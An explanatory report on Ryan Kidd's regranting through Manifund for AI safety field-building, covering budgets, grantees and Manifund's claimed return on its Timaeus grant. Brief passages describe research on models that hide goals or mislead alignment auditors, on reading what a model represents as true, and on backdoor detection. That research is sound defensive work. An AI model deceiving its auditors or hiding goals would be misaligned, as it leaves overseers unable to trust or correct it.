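# Ryan Kidd's Regranting on Manifund for AI Safety Field-Building

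## How Kidd's budget works and where the money went

Ryan Kidd is the chief executive of MATS, a programme that trains people to do research in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Since 2023 he has also been a regrantor on Manifund, a US charity and website that hosts public funding proposals and pays out grants. Donors supply a regrantor's budget, and the regrantor decides which grants to make and explains the choices publicly. By 4 November 2026 Kidd had completed 78 of these grants, called regrants, worth a total of $491,705. Most were for $5,000 or less. Many paid for field-building, which means adding people, skills, institutions or workplaces to AI safety rather than doing the research itself.

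### Kidd, MATS and Manifund

Kidd has a PhD in physics from the University of Queensland, where he also helped run a student group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He has led MATS under three titles. He lists himself as Co-Executive Director from 2022 to 2026 and CEO after that. Many of his grant rationales are older and use "Co-Director", as his Manifund profile still did in January 2025.

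MATS used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. The programme brings fellows to Berkeley and London for twelve weeks of research under experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the field's largest funders, recommended two grants to MATS totalling about $3.4 million, roughly seven times everything Kidd has regranted. Through MATS, Kidd also has an unusual view of who is trying to enter the field. He reported 1,220 applicants for the summer 2024 cohort alone.

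Manifund started its regranting programme in 2023 with about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor. It took the model from the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Future Fund had distributed around $100 million through regrantors and other routes before FTX collapsed. Manifund's first 14 regrantors had budgets between $50,000 and $400,000. According to Manifund, the anonymous donor nominated the people with $400,000 and Manifund's team chose those with $50,000. Kidd's first budget was $50,000, so the team presumably chose him.

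### From donor to grantee

Donors give to Manifund and either let its staff divide the money or name the regrantors who should receive it. Manifund asks large donors to add 5% for its running costs. Regrantors can give the money in their budgets to projects but can't withdraw it for themselves.

Someone who wants funding then posts a proposal on the site, with a description, a funding target and the minimum sum the project needs to go ahead. Sometimes the regrantor hears about a project first, talks to the person behind it and asks them to post a proposal. Either way, the regrantor decides alone, offers a sum and writes a public rationale. Kidd's longer rationales consistently cover his reasons for funding the project, his reservations, why he chose that amount and any conflicts of interest, in that order.

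Before sending any money, Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. Manifund's rules allow grants to individuals and registered charities, and to companies after further checks, but not to political campaigns. The staff can veto any grant but promise to "strongly defer" to the regrantor, so they mostly check eligibility and leave the regrantor alone to judge merit. If the grant passes, Manifund gets an agreement signed, sends the payment and handles the fiscal sponsorship, which lets charitable money reach people and projects without charitable status.

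In 2023 Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks after the first conversation. By 2025 it could get from recommendation to bank transfer in under a week when it had to. The regrantors in the first round were volunteers, and Manifund has since suggested that regrantors spend at least five hours a month on the work.

### The case for letting one person decide

The simplest argument for regranting is speed. A student who needs a plane ticket to a conference next month can't wait for a foundation's review cycle, and a new organisation may lose a hire while its application sits in a queue. Manifund also argues that a person acting alone will take chances that a committee would decide against, and that someone working in the field hears about good people before the large funders do. Regrantors can also make smaller grants. Manifund says that Longview, a philanthropic adviser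 and grantmaker, rarely considers grants under $200,000, so nearly all of Kidd's grants would be too small for it.

These arguments depend on counterfactual impact, meaning the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it, including what other funders would have paid. Manifund tells its regrantors to look for projects that the big funders haven't seen, and is less keen on grants to organisations that have already raised more than $1 million.

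The field already has organisations full of specialised, full-time grantmakers, but Manifund also gives budgets to people like Kidd, who makes grants in his spare time. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because each person's network contains a few very good opportunities that others can't see. A regrantor can fund those first and stop, whereas a professional has to move on to weaker ones. Manifund adds that new regrantors are quicker to find than new foundation staff, and that some of them learn to be good grantmakers by doing it.

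This argument seems right for the best few grants in someone's network, but it gets weaker the further a regrantor strays from what he knows. Kidd's second-largest grant, $25,000 to PIBBSS (now PrincInt) in 2024, fits it poorly. PIBBSS brings academics from other disciplines into AI safety, and Kidd wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate the speculative research it supports and would rather defer to experts. He also wrote that his money was "not very counterfactual" given the organisation's large budget. He still thought the grant worthwhile because the large funders were moving away from that kind of work. He may have been right, but a full-time grantmaker could have reached the same conclusion. Manifund's own evidence for the model is mostly a list of its successes, such as the research group Timaeus, which Kidd and three other regrantors funded in 2023. Manifund compiled that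 list while raising money for the next round.

Commenters on the 2023 launch also worried that regrantors who all know the same people would find the same projects. The Manifund team conceded that its first cohort leaned heavily towards the San Francisco Bay Area. Kidd works in that community too, but he is an Australian citizen who has kept up with the Australian AI safety scene, and he has repeatedly made grants in Sydney, Melbourne and New Zealand.

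### The account, 2023 to 2026

Kidd's Manifund profile includes a ledger of every payment in and out. The totals below are sums of its entries as of 4 November 2026.

Manifund put $50,000 into Kidd's budget in 2023, $250,000 in 2024, $100,000 in 2025 and $145,000 in 2026, the last in four instalments. The rest came from a $600 deposit in 2024, $11,100 from other users of the site and a few dollars in tips. Subtracting the $491,705 he gave out leaves exactly the $65,000 balance on his profile. The account also received $290,323 for MATS's own fundraising page, but that money went out through separate withdrawals and is not part of his regranting.

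The main deposits appear in the ledger only as "Manifund Bank", with no donor's name, so if Kidd ever added his own money, it would look the same as everyone else's.

Kidd has spent most of his money before each new deposit. His first five grants used up exactly the first $50,000 before the 2024 deposit arrived, and he had about $14,000 left when the 2025 money came in and about $11,000 before the first instalment of 2026. One commenter at the launch had worried that regrantors would struggle to find enough good projects and leave their budgets unspent, but Kidd hasn't had that problem. If anything, he has sped up. The 23 grants he made in the little over six months after the first 2026 deposit came to $101,141, about what he had given in the ten months before.

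The median grant is $5,000, and the smallest, to a forecasting tournament, is $250. The 51 grants of $5,000 or less add up to $142,640, or 29% of the money. The nine payments of more than $10,000 account for 38%.

| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Textbook | $39,000 |
| PIBBSS (now PrincInt) | $25,000 |
| Timaeus | $20,000 |
| AI Policy Breakthroughs (project page since deleted) | $20,000 |
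| Luthien | $20,000 |
| Inspect Evals | $19,997 |
| Catalyze Impact, incubator pilot | $15,000 |
| Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) | $14,901 |
| AI Governance Exchange | $12,000 |

Kidd decides how much to give in different ways. He gave PIBBSS the project's minimum funding so that it could go ahead while other donors made up their minds. In 2024 the organisers of a conference on AI, animals and digital minds asked for help with a $5,500 event. Kidd wanted to support the sessions on whether AI systems might be sentient, but thought donors interested in animal welfare could pay for the rest. He estimated that a quarter of the sessions were on digital minds, so he took a quarter of the cost, $1,375, and rounded it up to $1,500. Later that year he applied the same fraction to the larger budget of the 2025 conference and gave $7,500. He described the $2,000 he gave to Calibration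 City, a site that tracks the accuracy of prediction markets, as "somewhat arbitrarily" chosen. He wanted to leave room for other donors, and he rated the project below the ones to which he had given $5,000 or more.

### Many grants, small sums

Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public dashboard, lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million between April 2025 and June 2026. Kidd made 38 of them, more than any other regrantor. They total $213,329 according to his ledger, which is about a quarter of the grants and a tenth of the money. His grants averaged about $5,600, compared with roughly $16,500 for everyone else's. Austin Chen of Manifund made the second-most grants, 30, and they were also mostly small.

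Other regrantors tend to make a few large grants. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave $200,000 to the research group Forethought in February 2026. Kidd gave the same group $5,000. When Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and research programmes, was running out of money in June 2025, the independent researcher Richard Ngo gave $100,000 and Kidd gave $10,000 in two payments. In cases like these, Kidd's money is very unlikely to have decided whether the project survived. It may have served more as a public endorsement, which has some value when a young organisation applies to bigger funders, though it is hard to say how much.

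Of Kidd's 38 grants in this period, 17 went to projects that at least one other regrantor also funded. The other 21, worth about $100,000, went to projects that no other regrantor funded. A few of those grants were large, including the ones to Luthien and the AI Governance Exchange, but most were for things like travel, a local group in Los Angeles or a seminar series. Donors outside the regranting programme may have helped with some of these projects. If Kidd's private knowledge is leading him to projects that nobody else would fund, they should be among these 21.

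### What he asked for and what he funded

On his profile, Kidd describes his ethics as largely preference utilitarian, meaning roughly that what matters is how far people get what they want, and says he is deeply concerned about near-term existential risk. His three stated priorities are neglected safety work that does little to make AI systems more capable; democratic oversight of dangerous technology, especially AI and synthetic biology; and making society more resilient to shocks such as pandemics, great-power war and totalitarianism. Almost any AI safety grant could fit one of these priorities.

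His requests for proposals are more specific, and so easier to check against the ledger. He asks for:

- funding for PhDs in AI safety, and an advisory service to help students choose a supervisor and topic
- critical examination of the field's overall strategy, and surveys of expert opinion on it
- ways to develop "Connectors", MATS's term for researchers who link exploratory theory with experiment
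- shared workspaces in AI hubs outside the Bay Area and London
- incubators for new organisations and companies
- new nonprofits that aim to benefit AI safety

Some of these requests have clear matches among Kidd's grants. He funded Catalyze Impact, which is an incubator, and he funded PIBBSS largely for its ability to develop Connectors, which he thought MATS was poorly set up to do. He paid $5,167 towards an office in Sydney. Among new nonprofits, he backed Timaeus and later, in early 2026, Transluce with $10,000 and Evitable with $5,000. For strategy work, he gave $5,000 each to Forethought and *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might develop. But the requests have barely changed since January 2025, and the Catalyze and PIBBSS grants are older than that, so the list may partly describe what he had already found worth funding.

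PhD support is the clearest gap between Kidd's requests and his grants. It comes first among his requests, but no entry in the ledger is recognisably a PhD stipend or an advisory service. The nearest is $500 towards graduate school application fees. Some of the research grants may have gone to doctoral students, which the project titles wouldn't reveal, but $5,000 covers little of a PhD, and a budget of this size may be unsuited to funding one. The ledger also has no obvious match for the surveys of expert opinion he requested.

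Kidd also gave a good deal of money to things he never asked for. Film, video, journalism and theatre received $35,100, including $10,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, $6,500 for a musical about AI safety and $6,000 to finish a documentary on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Another ten payments, totalling $12,652, helped people attend or present at conferences. Grants like these depend on who posts a proposal and when, and a regrantor who can pay within days will see many such proposals.

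## Grants to MATS alumni and early-career researchers

Kidd's first regrant went to a project by Jesse Hoogland, whose work he had already seen when Hoogland took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23. Later in 2023, Hoogland and three colleagues asked Manifund's regrantors to fund six months of research into a new way of studying neural networks, and Kidd gave them $20,000 of his first $50,000. The project became Timaeus, and Manifund now thinks funding it may have been the best AI safety grant of that year. Kidd explained this grant at length, and its results are much easier to trace than those of his other grants to MATS alumni.

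### Developmental interpretability

To train a neural network, a computer repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers, or weights, to reduce its errors. Nobody decides what each weight will do. Interpretability researchers try to work that out, usually by searching a trained network for circuits, which are groups of weights that together do something recognisable. Researchers in developmental interpretability study the network while it is still learning. They think that much of its structure appears in sudden steps, which they call phase transitions by analogy with water freezing. If they are right, researchers could identify these steps and see what changed at each one. They might also catch a dangerous ability or value as it forms.

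The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. In this theory, each kind of solution a network could learn has a score of roughly nL + λ log n, and the learner favours the solution with the lowest score. Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. With few examples, a simple but inaccurate solution can have the lowest score. As n grows, the first term grows faster than the second, so the learner eventually switches to a more accurate and more complex solution. But the formula describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and real training may not follow it. When Timaeus launched, its founders said the strongest critique they knew was that, although phase transitions do happen in training, it wasn't clear how common they were or whether they made a good target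 for alignment work.

Hoogland's team posted a proposal on Manifund to test this approach, starting with small artificial networks that researchers use to study how a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. They would then study induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern by copying what came next the last time, and other models with known circuits. In each case they would look for transitions using the network's errors and estimates of the learning coefficient, analyse the circuits at each transition, and compare them with the circuits in the finished network. They also planned a confidential assessment of whether the work could speed up AI capabilities. After six months they hoped to have papers and a clear idea of whether the approach was viable, and they wrote that they expected it would be.

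### Why Kidd gave $20,000

Four regrantors (Kidd, Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch) gave the project a total of $143,200, according to *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025). Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and a profile in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* traces Hoogland's interest in how AI systems develop during training to that period. Hubinger funded the project first, and Manifund says that Weinberg and Kidd added money because of his endorsement.

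Kidd wrote that Hoogland had done impressive research at MATS and engaged well with criticism and with other people's projects. Kidd had recently met Daniel Murfet, the University of Melbourne mathematician who first proposed the approach, and thought Murfet could build Australia's first dedicated academic AI safety lab. He had also noticed at MATS that many former physicists and mathematicians wanted to work on AI safety but had no obvious way to enter the field, and this research could use their skills.

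Hoogland and Murfet also told Kidd that they needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. Kidd thought that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), another large AI safety funder, were more reluctant to pay, "or at least slower". Both later gave Timaeus far more than the regrantors did, so they were only slower. Hoogland had estimated that one paper would cost $40,000, about a year of a research assistant's time, so Kidd gave enough for half a paper and encouraged other regrantors to fund the other half.

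Kidd admitted that he didn't entirely grasp the research direction, even after reading several of the team's posts and watching several of their talks. He wrote that he could have spent longer on it but was already "more than confident enough to recommend $20k". That seems reasonable for a grant of this size, since Kidd knew Hoogland, and Hubinger was better placed to judge the research. But the regrantors' endorsements were less independent than they might look to another funder. Kidd cited Hubinger's support as a reason for his own, and Hubinger had been Hoogland's mentor and went on to advise Timaeus.

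### From Timaeus to Resolution

Hoogland's team announced Timaeus as an organisation in October 2023. According to Manifund (2026), it went on to receive $455,000 from SFF that autumn, further grants through Manifund and SFF in 2024, and $2 million and $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit that also brings in researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Four of the seven people Resolution lists as its founding team came from Timaeus, including Hoogland and Murfet. The research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist.

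Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution's founders want better reasons to believe it will behave as intended. They plan to pursue several lines of theoretical and experimental research at once and automate as much of it as they can. Coefficient Giving has granted them $160 million, which Resolution describes as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

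The research itself is harder to assess. Richardson, who works at Manifund, wrote in 2025 that Timaeus and its collaborators had published numerous papers and that the importance of phase transitions seemed to have held up. He also called his views "low-confidence hot takes" and said he wasn't well placed to judge the agenda's chances. Resolution's founders think the theory may show when in training to intervene, but can't by itself show what behaviour to aim for.

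In Manifund's *Final update and close-out* (2026), Timaeus gave a more detailed account of a later project, to which Kidd didn't contribute. The team had asked for $670,000 for four pieces of research and received $80,680. One piece contributed to a paper that the UK AI Security Institute funded. Another led to a position paper and to continuing work on biases in the models that score an AI system's answers during training. The team never built the third, a detector for hidden backdoors, though someone else completed a similar project. They didn't attempt the fourth. Mixed outcomes like these are probably normal for research, but they make it hard to tell which donor paid for which result.

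### Manifund's "53x return"

Manifund has tried to measure the success of the 2023 grants by treating Timaeus as a startup. It counts the $599,700 that Timaeus raised that year as a single investment round and credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million. Manifund thinks about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but chose 20% to be conservative, in case Irving deserves much of the credit. The $32 million is 53 times what Timaeus raised, so the regrantors' $143,000 would now be "worth" $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had put into regranting altogether.

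The 20% is still a guess, and about a third of the $160 million is conditional. The result changes a good deal with either assumption:

| Share credited to Timaeus | Part of the grant counted | Return on 2023 donations | "Value" of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $160 million | 53x | $7.64 million |
| 20% | $108 million (base only) | 36x | $5.16 million |
| 10% | $160 million | 27x | $3.82 million |
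| 10% | $108 million (base only) | 18x | $2.58 million |

With the base grant alone, the Timaeus regrants would roughly pay back Manifund's whole regranting budget. With a 10% share they wouldn't come close.

The comparison with a startup also leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its "impact equity" every year, so its value rises in proportion to the money it raises. But each time a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept about half of their stake, and the figure of 53 would fall to about 27.

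More importantly, the figure measures money raised, not progress in making AI safer. Investors value a startup for the profits they expect from it, whereas a grant is a cost whose worth depends on the research it produces. If Resolution spent the full $160 million and learned nothing, Manifund's calculation would still give 53. At most, the figure shows how highly Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder so far, rates the people involved. That is real evidence, since Coefficient Giving presumably vetted them carefully before committing so much, but it is one funder's prediction.

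Manifund also chose this example after it knew the outcome. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) defends the practice by arguing that most of the good in philanthropy comes from a few hits, so "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". The argument has some merit, because if $7.6 million were the right measure, Timaeus alone would justify the programme even if every other grant had achieved nothing. But it relies on the most favourable row of the table, and it doesn't show donors how often a regrantor like Kidd finds a grantee as successful as Timaeus.

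The team had already applied to SFF and to Lightspeed, another grant programme, when they posted their proposal. Richardson thinks they would probably have got their later funding without the regrants, though he adds that it wasn't guaranteed. If he is right, the regrantors can take credit for saving time but not for a share of Resolution.

Hoogland's account supports this more modest claim. He told Manifund that the money "meant that we could start months earlier than we otherwise would have." He is probably being somewhat generous, as a grateful grantee quoted in Manifund's fundraising, but the claim fits what he had told Kidd about needing to hire within a week. He is also fairly sure that having public backers helped him get money from SFF and others. Manifund (2025) credits the early comments from Hubinger and Kidd in particular.

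The value of those months is unclear. Manifund cites the forecast *AI 2040*, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research, and infers that starting a safety project three months sooner is very valuable. This holds only if a head start in 2023 lasts until then, and later hiring and funding could easily have made up for a three-month delay. Kidd's share of the effect is smaller still, because Hubinger had already put money in. The $20,000 most likely let the team hire sooner and do a little more exploratory work, which still looks like a good use of the money.

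### Cadenza Labs, Athena and Coordinal Research

Kidd's second regrant, $5,000 in late 2023, went to Cadenza Labs, an interpretability group of four MATS alumni. They wanted to find out what a language model treats as true by examining its internal activity rather than relying on what it writes. They started with a method called Contrast-Consistent Search. A researcher gives the model a statement and its negation, and the method looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that behaves like a probability. If the pattern assigns 90% to the statement, it should assign about 10% to the negation. The researcher doesn't have to label the statements as true or false in advance. A reliable version could help detect a model that asserts things it internally represents as false. However, the results depended too much on how the prompt was worded, and Cadenza wanted to fix that.

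The group's previous grant had run out that September. Their Manifund proposal set a minimum budget that would pay four people for three months. Manifund records only $7,710 in donations, of which Kidd gave about $5,000 (65%). Cadenza later reported on the site that the money had mainly covered flights, food and accommodation for two people during a stay at FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley, along with some computing and conference costs. There they worked mostly on a paper about improving these methods, and a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it. That is a respectable result for $5,000, but the group had been studying the method since April 2023 and might well have written something similar without the trip.

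In 2024, Kidd granted $8,000 to Athena, a mentorship programme for women in AI safety research. Its founder, Claire Short, had been in the same MATS cohort as Hoogland. She had run the programme once, with 12 mentors, 13 fellows and a week-long retreat in Oxford, and was seeking funding for a second round. Kidd asked Manifund to reopen her proposal after it had closed.

In the discussion on Manifund's *Athena 2.0*, Neel Nanda asked Short what evidence she had that the first round had worked. Some participants had gone on to MATS, but Nanda pointed out that they might have got in anyway. Short replied that her surveys were positive but hadn't asked about this directly. The closest question was whether Athena offered advantages that participants couldn't find elsewhere. Ten said yes, one thought other fellowships were also good, and one said "to some extent". Twelve answers from people who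 had just finished a free programme can't settle Nanda's question. Kidd may have had better information, since he could see how Athena's fellows did at MATS, but he doesn't appear to have published a rationale for this grant or for the one to Cadenza.

His $8,000 is the only donation to the second round listed on Short's Manifund profile, and she doesn't seem to have posted a report on how she used it. Athena did continue: *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* (2025) invited applications for a ten-week remote programme by late August 2025.

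Coordinal Research, which got $10,000 from Kidd in 2025, aims to use AI to automate safety research. Ronak Mehta, one of its two founders, wrote in the group's Manifund proposal that he had spent the summer and autumn of 2024 at MATS working on AI systems with provable safety guarantees. He formed the team with Jacques Thibodeau at Catalyze Impact, an incubator that Kidd had also funded.

### Travel and small research grants

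Kidd also gives much smaller sums to individuals, only some of whom have a connection to MATS. In April 2025 he gave $600 to Matthew Farr, who had attended MATS the previous summer and had a poster at the Tokyo AI Safety Conference. Farr explained in *Urgent top-up funding to present poster at the Tokyo AI Safety Conference* that he had been offered up to $1,500 for travel, but so late that it no longer covered a reasonable flight. He could add only about $250 himself. Kidd's $600 therefore probably determined whether Farr could go. It is harder to tell whether Kidd's much larger grant to Timaeus made such a difference.

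Farr reported that he made about five new contacts, strengthened about three existing ones and had four conversations about his research that he considered valuable or important. But he didn't connect with the Tokyo AI safety community as much as he had hoped, and he thought the trip "wasn't extremely productive" for sharing his work more widely. Candid reports like this help a regrantor, who otherwise hears mostly from people whose projects went well.

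Later in 2025 Kidd gave $900 to help a student present a paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The student's supervisor, Chris Wendler, requested the money in Manifund's *Enabling a Student to Present his Mechanistic Interpretability Work at NeurIPS* (2025). The paper used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to study how AI systems generate images. Three conferences had rejected earlier versions. Wendler had already found $800 of the $1,900 the trip would cost. He put in $100 of his own and thanked Kidd and another donor for the rest, but doesn't appear to have reported on the trip.

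In 2026 Kidd covered the full $2,030 that a researcher in India had requested in Manifund's *ICML Workshop Travel* (2026). The money was for a flight to Seoul, a visa, registration and a few days' expenses at a workshop on 11 July. He had done the research in a fellowship that didn't pay for travel. He and his collaborators had trained 11 versions of a small language model to have different characters, then tested each version against 11 sets of values. Most versions picked up the intended values, but training often shifted other values as well. The conference's listing for *Side Effects of Character Training* shows that the workshop accepted the paper, but not whether he made the trip.

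Kidd doesn't appear to have given public reasons for any of these three travel grants. For Tokyo, the only explanation on the project page is a line from Austin Chen, who approved it as a low-budget way for Farr to attend and share his work. A full rationale for $600 would probably take more of Kidd's time than it was worth. The lack of one is harder to excuse for the $5,000 he gave an undergraduate in 2026 to test alignment audits, because he has written detailed rationales for grants of $1,500 and $2,000.

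An alignment audit is an investigation, often by another AI system, into whether a model has a hidden goal or habit. Researchers test their auditing methods on models deliberately given such goals or habits. The student, whose mentor was in MATS at the time, wanted to know how well the methods work when a model knows about the audit and tries to mislead the auditor. In an update to *Stress-testing alignment auditing methods of AuditBench* on Manifund, the student reported that early results from three models suggested one method that reads a model's internal activity was harder to fool than the others. This result is uncertain because the student had found a bug that gave the simulated adversary access to notes on past strategies. The student asked for another $5,000, or $2,500 to repeat the experiments without the bug.

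## Grants for teaching, training and workplaces

In 2024 Kidd gave his largest grant, $39,000, to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Markov Grey, who were writing a textbook on AI safety. He explained this grant in detail, along with several others that paid to train newcomers or give them somewhere to work. Some grantees later published figures on their work, so his predictions about these grants are easier to check than those about most of his research grants.

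### The AI Safety Atlas

Segerie taught AI safety at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in Paris. Most courses elsewhere followed a syllabus from the training organisation BlueDot Impact that consisted largely of links to blog posts and papers. In their proposal on Manifund, Segerie and Grey argued that these texts used different words for the same ideas and required knowledge that beginners didn't have. Grey had been through five of the courses as a participant or facilitator. In his experience, half the group had dropped out by the fourth week, and often only two or three of the original 10 to 12 still attended regularly at the end. The textbook would replace the links with one continuous text. Each chapter would have a one-page summary for readers short of time, and the heaviest technical detail would go in appendices. They had written about half of it without funding and thought they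 needed another six months.

Kidd believed the field should grow 10 to 100 times larger over the next 10 to 20 years, with student groups driving much of that growth. He thought these groups needed "plug-and-play" curricula, especially at universities with no AI safety course. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, already had a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, but Kidd saw it mainly as an introduction, whereas Segerie and Grey meant to cover current technical research in depth. He also liked BlueDot's courses, but saw no reason why only two organisations should provide this kind of material.

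He had some doubts. He didn't know Grey well, or Vincent Corruble, the Sorbonne professor who had offered to proofread, and he advised the authors to find more editors who knew AI governance and strategy. He also thought the book would need continual updating, and therefore long-term funding and a permanent home.

The $39,000 was the project's minimum funding. Grey couldn't start full-time work until he had six months of funding confirmed, so a smaller grant would have achieved little. Kidd gave no more because he had other good uses for the money and thought the authors could raise the rest elsewhere. To judge whether the book was worth that much, he compared it with his 2023 grants. His budget had since grown fivefold, so he asked whether the book exceeded the standard he would have set for a $7,800 grant in 2023, and he thought it probably did.

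Both sums are 15.6% of the year's budget, so under this rule a grant must do the same amount of good to earn the same share of the budget, whatever the budget's size. With five times the money, Kidd would accept a fifth as much good per dollar. A donor who is running out of good projects has to lower his standard somewhat, but this is a steep drop, and it would be too steep if Kidd was seeing more good proposals than in 2023. However, he said only that the book met this standard, and it may have far exceeded it.

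Kidd also thought Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants, were relatively unlikely to pay for the book. But Open Philanthropy did fund it. According to the team's 2025 Manifund proposal, *AI Safety Atlas*, Open Philanthropy and Kidd's regrant together paid for the first six months. The textbook, also titled *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), credits only Open Philanthropy. So other money was available, though perhaps not soon enough for Grey to start when he did.

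The finished version is a free website with nine chapters, discussion guides for people running courses, and live forecasts in the text. Its permanent home is CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which Segerie directs. CeSIA's head of policy became a contributing author, which partly met Kidd's request for governance expertise. But by early 2025 Grey was still the only full-time worker, and the team was finding it increasingly hard to keep up with new research. It was asking for at least €47,000 to continue for another six months. Readers rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7.

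At that point the team counted more than 400 students and described the growth as largely organic. About 350 students a year came from the ENS courses, which CeSIA teaches, and from ML4Good, a series of bootcamps that CeSIA created, so most of the early readers were in courses connected to the authors. Use also grew elsewhere, with AI Safety Collab going from about 80 students using the text to more than 300 in the second quarter of 2025. CeSIA's *Impact* now claims more than 1,000 students reached directly and projects 7,300 independent readers a year. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie has since written of "thousands of students a year", which seems to include the independent readers.

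It is less clear how much those readers learn. The authors reported that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred an early version of the book to BlueDot's materials, but again they were attending a related bootcamp. The authors had also hoped that BlueDot, which expected about 1,000 students a year, would adopt the book, but in 2025 they still described BlueDot as curating other people's explanations. Even so, $39,000 looks like a modest price for helping to produce a text that courses in several countries chose to use again.

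### Connectors, Iterators and PIBBSS

Kidd's $25,000 grant to PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt) supported a kind of training that he thought MATS did poorly. MATS had interviewed 31 people who lead or hire for technical AI safety teams, and used their answers to sort researchers into types. "Iterators" develop an existing line of research, usually through experiments. "Connectors" link theory to experiment and sometimes start a new line of research. "Amplifiers" help other researchers get more done, for example by managing them.

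Employers mostly wanted Iterators and Amplifiers. According to MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, demand for Connectors came mainly from academia and independent research, and becoming one required long immersion in the field's debates. Kidd still thought Connectors were very important, because the few who succeed become well known in AI safety and usually build an organisation or team around their ideas.

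He gave several reasons why MATS rarely produced Connectors. The programme then lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and he thought a Connector needed one to two years to develop. MATS also picked applicants for their fit with an established mentor rather than for their own research ideas, and mostly taught them technical skills. Participants worked on a mentor's project, which gave them little practice at finding gaps in the field as a whole.

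Among the academics PIBBSS had recruited, Kidd was impressed by Adam Shai, who studied the inner workings of AI models using computational mechanics, a theory of what a system must remember to predict its future. Kidd also mentioned Gabriel Weil, who works on using tort law to make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. Kidd thought such speculative work would matter most in bad scenarios, such as if early AI systems are no help in aligning later ones, or if capabilities jump suddenly. He preferred MATS's mix of roughly half basic and half applied research as an overall strategy. But MATS and the AI companies were already supporting the more conventional work, so he thought a programme like PIBBSS could add more by supporting unusual, speculative research.

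He therefore worried that PIBBSS was turning towards mainstream interpretability. It might find funding more easily there, but the field would lose a reputable home for odd ideas, so he urged the organisation to "embrace the weird". He hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its fellows. MATS had found selection hard even with established mentors, so he asked PIBBSS to publish its process and invite criticism. PrincInt doesn't seem to have abandoned theory, since it advertised a research residency for 2026 with Iliad, a group that works on the mathematics of alignment.

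Kidd declared no conflict of interest. He was probably right that his money wasn't very counterfactual. Longterm Wiki's grant database entry *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists three Open Philanthropy grants to PIBBSS totalling $1,686,290. Kidd's $25,000 is about 1.5% of that. So at least one of the large funders he thought were moving away from such research kept funding PIBBSS, on a much larger scale than he did.

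About 18 months after the MATS report, Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that Amplifiers were the low-hanging fruit of field-building. He still asks for projects that develop Connectors. These positions are compatible because employers will pay for an Amplifier, whereas a would-be Connector may need donor funding for a year or two before anyone can tell whether their ideas are good.

### Paying for a quarter of a conference

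Kidd gave $1,500 to the 2024 conference on AI, animals and digital minds to cover only the quarter of the programme he wanted to support. He disagreed with some of the rest. The organisers were interested in aligning early, very powerful AI systems with the interests of nonhumans, which Kidd thought would complicate an already dangerous period. He wanted people to first build AI that democratic institutions could correct, then work out what is best for nonhumans. He did not object to using AI for animal welfare.

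Counting sessions doesn't measure what a donation changes, though it is a fair way to divide an event's costs. Dropping a quarter of the talks wouldn't reduce the venue's price by a quarter. The organisers had already held the event with no guarantee of funding, so the $1,500 couldn't affect whether it happened. It could still encourage them to hold another, and Kidd also helped pay for the 2025 conference.

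### Teaching on Saturdays

Kidd was willing to cover the full cost in Australia because he thought he knew the people there better than other funders did. In *Help Launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Yanni Kyriacos asked for $14,901 to run a part-time version of ARENA, a UK course that trains research engineers for AI safety. ARENA takes five weeks full-time, but TARA's participants would study during the week and meet on Saturdays in their own cities, so they could keep their jobs. Kyriacos estimated that flying people in and housing them would cost five to ten times as much.

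Kidd, an unpaid adviser to Kyriacos's organisation, AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, had been going to Australian conferences for five years. MATS had accepted about 12 Australians, around 4% of its alumni, and he said they "did great". He had also met students and software engineers who wanted this training but couldn't leave work for a month. The alumni are evidence that Australia's best applicants are strong, but they were all able to join a selective programme abroad. Kidd's conversations with the students and engineers are better evidence about the people TARA was for, though he didn't say how many he had.

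He was concerned that Kyriacos hadn't yet found a good teaching assistant, and that some graduates might use their new skills to make AI more capable rather than safer. But the course was cheap. With 25 participants, it would cost $596 per person, or $459 if Kyriacos found free rooms and returned the money budgeted for them.

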